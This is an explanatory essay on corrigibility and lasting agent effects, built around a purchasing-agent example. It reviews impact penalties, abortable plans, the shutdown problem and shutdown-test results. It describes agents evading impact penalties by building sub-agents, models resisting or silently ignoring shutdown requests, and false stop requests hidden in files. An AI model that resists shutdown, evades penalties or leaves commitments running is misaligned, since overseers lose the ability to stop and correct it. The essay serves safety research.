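Holtman's proof that the design is corrigible assumes that the agent's own interest will be enough to keep its sub-agents under control. This is doubtful for an agent with a deadline. The purchasing agent may want to control its sub-agent until 17:00 on Friday, but it gains nothing from letting the company stop the sub-agent on Saturday. If its goal counts later savings, it would prefer that the company be unable to stop the sub-agent.

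Making the safe choice easier seems the most practical suggestion, since it works without a perfect definition of a sub-agent. A scheduler already does this, for ordinary jobs as well as sub-agents, if it gives every job an end date unless an employee removes it.

### Penalties for changing the world

Holtman's penalty applies to one kind of bad outcome. A broader approach penalises an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. In the version that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe, the agent's reward at each step is:

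reward for the task − β × distance between the actual state and a baseline state

The number β sets how cautious the agent should be. The baseline describes how the world would otherwise have been, and each obvious choice causes a different problem:

| Baseline | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| The world when the agent started | The agent prevents changes that aren't its business, such as a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt |
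| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent can put a vase on the belt unpenalised, because the vase is still intact one step later |

The last row is a small example of the problem of leftovers, and the remedy is an inaction rollout. The system makes two forecasts of what will happen if the agent does nothing from now on, one with its last action and one without it. Any difference between them is a delayed effect of that action. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off, so the rollout shows almost exactly what the company wants to know on Friday, which is what will still happen if the agent stops now.

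But the forecast has to reach far enough. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such methods, points out that a limited window misses any impact after it. At 17:00 on Friday, a 48-hour forecast misses the Monday order, which is 64 hours away. Krakovna and colleagues avoid a sharp limit by counting all later steps with decreasing weight. If each hour counts for 99 per cent of the one before, a lasting change that starts on Monday at 09:00 has a weight of about 53 per cent, while a contract that renews itself in a year has practically none.

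Rollouts also give the agent no reason to clean up afterwards. In an example from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent opens the front door to leave the house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door later doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent leaves it open. A purchasing agent that was penalized in advance for starting a background program would likewise gain nothing by switching it off.

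Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted would fix this, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* recommends it. But that comparison also made the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that nobody has found a baseline that encourages agents to undo harmful changes and leave useful ones alone. Undoing old changes can also do harm, because people may have come to rely on them. If the office has counted on the Monday order for three months, quietly deleting it could be worse than leaving it in place.

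### Abilities instead of outcomes

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise changes in what the agent could do, a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer chooses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Write Qᵢ(action) for how well the agent could still do at goal i after an action:

penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

An action that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, so it gets a large penalty even if nobody listed the equipment. In small simulated worlds, as few as five random goals were enough. The penalty also applies to gains in ability, because otherwise the agent could make itself harder to shut down without a penalty.

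Delayed effects are a problem for this method too. Suppose the agent will be off after two steps unless it disables its off switch, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actually shutting down. A version of the agent without a model of the future failed such a test for this reason. Turner and colleagues propose rollouts as a solution.

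*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the method to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during use, which limits how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This makes it easier to choose the right amount of caution, but the limit presumably covers only outcomes that the system observes and scores.

Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, found a more basic weakness, which is that the agent can build a sub-agent to which the penalty doesn't apply. In one of his examples, an agent has to press a distant button in a grid. Teleporters would get it there quickly, but using one would greatly increase its abilities, so the penalty keeps it away from them. It escapes the penalty like this:

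1. It builds a sub-agent from nearby parts. Its own abilities stay the same throughout, so it pays nothing.
2. It then does nothing, for ever. The system compares its actions with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at zero.
3. The sub-agent uses a teleporter and presses the button.

Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted doesn't reliably help. In another of Armstrong's grids, the agent itself must take a 28-move detour to avoid a penalty, while a sub-agent could reach the button in nine moves. Building a sub-agent is worthwhile if it takes fewer than 19 moves. In Armstrong's analysis, Krakovna and colleagues' measure, which penalises only losses of ability, was harder to evade this way than attainable utility.

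The penalty counts what the agent can do through a sub-agent that follows its orders, which is close to what Miller calls authority. It leaves out a sub-agent that no longer takes orders, so an agent can lower its penalty by giving up control of a sub-agent, the opposite of what a company would want before a deadline.

One person who replied to Armstrong agreed that this was the main open problem for impact penalties, but expected that somebody could define an agent's own power in a way that solves it. Another suggested that building a powerful sub-agent would probably change the original agent's abilities and so trigger the penalty anyway. Armstrong answered that the agent could program the sub-agent to cancel out those changes. The penalty could instead count what anybody could achieve, but the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

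Defining a sub-agent precisely doesn't look promising either. *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that any imperfect definition gives the agent a reason to build something that falls just outside it. In one of Armstrong's examples, a rolling boulder serves the purpose of a sub-agent.

### Plans with a way out

An agent can also prepare for being stopped. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that has to paint a car pink and does so by building tiny machines that copy themselves. A shutdown button stops the AI, but the machines may carry on. An abort button would make all the machines and their copies destroy themselves, with very little further action by the AI. This works only if the AI has built them to do this from the start. The abort and the steps already taken should together affect the world as little as possible.

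For the purchasing agent, an abortable plan would require a way out of each commitment before the agent makes it:

| Commitment | Way out that the agent prepares |
| --- | --- |
| Sub-agent | a credential that the company can revoke, and no right to create others |
| Monday order | a cancellation command that an employee can use |
| Maintenance contract | a break clause |
| Custom-made furniture | none once the supplier starts work, so an employee decides first |

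It must also be possible to cancel an agent's commitments after its authority has ended. If only the agent can cancel the Monday order, nobody can cancel it once the agent's permission ends at 17:00. An employee or a separate program therefore needs permission to cancel the order, but doesn't need permission to buy.

Yudkowsky's idea addresses what an agent leaves running, which a simple shutdown button doesn't. But the entry is only a paragraph long and doesn't explain how to make an agent want to plan this way. An agent that wanted its work to last would have good reason to prepare a cancellation that didn't quite work, so the company should test the cancellation before Friday.

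### The shutdown problem

Most theoretical work since 2015 has focused on whether the agent itself will stop. *The shutdown problem* describes a button that immediately shuts an agent down, and considers how to design a useful agent that will leave the button alone. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has developed this approach furthest, wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

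Thornley proved that it is hard to stop agents with fairly ordinary preferences from interfering with their shutdown button. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed to what it expects when it is, it will try to prevent the press. Suppose an agent expects 100 points if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. The chance of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone and 10 per cent if it interferes, so interfering raises its expected score from 50 to 90.

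Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between histories of different lengths. It can prefer one way of working until Friday to another, but it has no preference between working until Friday and working until Saturday, so it has no reason to give up anything to run longer. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

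None of Thornley's three conditions covers what the agent leaves behind, so whether the solution limits lasting effects depends on what the agent's score includes. Suppose the agent will shut down on Friday at 17:00 whatever it does, but can set up the successor first. The histories with and without the successor are equally long, so the agent is allowed to prefer one to the other. If its score includes savings made after shutdown, it will set up the successor and then shut down without resisting. If its score ends at shutdown, it has no reason to set up a successor or to clean up anything it leaves behind.

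Having a successor can even make an agent easier to shut down, so an agent's willingness to stop is poor evidence that nothing will continue after it. Suppose the agent that expected 100 points if it kept running has a successor that would earn 95 after a shutdown. Interfering with the button then raises its expected score only from 97.5 to 99.5. If interfering carries a 5-point penalty, the agent accepts the shutdown when it has a successor and resists when it doesn't.

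Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) doubts that the existing arguments establish a serious risk of existential catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, including respecting what people want, so the arguments need further assumptions about how it balances them. Thorstad also points out that preferences can depend on a request. For example, a dog may want to eat something disgusting from the street but still drop it when its owner asks.

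The experimental evidence is also inconclusive. In tests that Thorstad reviews, the three most capable of 13 models avoided a shutdown script 88 to 95 per cent of the time to finish a series of maths problems. A plain instruction to comply reduced this to between 0 and 2 per cent for two of them, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by other researchers, explaining to three models how to shut down eliminated the resistance. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions make agents less useful.

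These are reasonable criticisms of the claim that agents will resist shutdown. But Thorstad deliberately sets aside the requirement most relevant to effects that outlast an agent's authority, which is that people can still shut a system down as it changes and grows.

### What current shutdown tests measure

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest shutdown tests so far. The researchers took recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and recorded how a model responded. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. The recordings covered software bugs, command-line tasks and real developers' conversations with coding agents. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in 50 recordings of each of the three types, for 63,000 trials in all.

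Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the trials with software bugs, 3.6 per cent with command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent with developers' conversations. The rates varied widely between models, and were usually higher in a smaller test without signatures. All figures in the table are percentages of trials in which the model didn't comply:

| Model | Bugs | Command line | Conversations | Bugs, no signature | Command line, no signature |
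| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 3.7 | 23.0 |

Doubts about who sent the request explain only some of the failures. In the developers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified that the signature was genuine. Some models put finishing their work first. Kimi, for example, verified one request but postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a completed fix. When told in a request that the budget was nearly used up, Kimi treated this as a reason to hurry. In the test without signatures, the model silently carried on working in 77 per cent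 of the failures.

An agent that stops readily can also be stopped by people who have no authority over it. Biyani and colleagues also hid false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their work, again without signatures. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok for 15, Fable for one and Qwen for none. Anyone who can edit a supplier's price list could probably have stopped a purchasing agent built on Gemini by hiding such a request in the list.

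The test doesn't check what an agent leaves running. If a model replies that it chooses to terminate, the test counts that as a stop, but Biyani and colleagues state that this doesn't show that the process stays shut down. They block any task commands the model proposes after the request, so it can't set up a successor then. They also don't look for background programs or scheduled jobs from earlier in the recorded work. They acknowledge that an agent could pass by manipulating its operator into never sending a request.

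A low failure rate in this test suggests that a model will stop when told to, but the test doesn't measure whether the Monday order still arrives. To measure that, researchers would have to let an agent work in a live system with simulated suppliers, give it a reason to keep its work going, and tell it to stop on Friday at 17:00. They would then keep the suppliers running and check whether an order arrives on Monday at 09:00.
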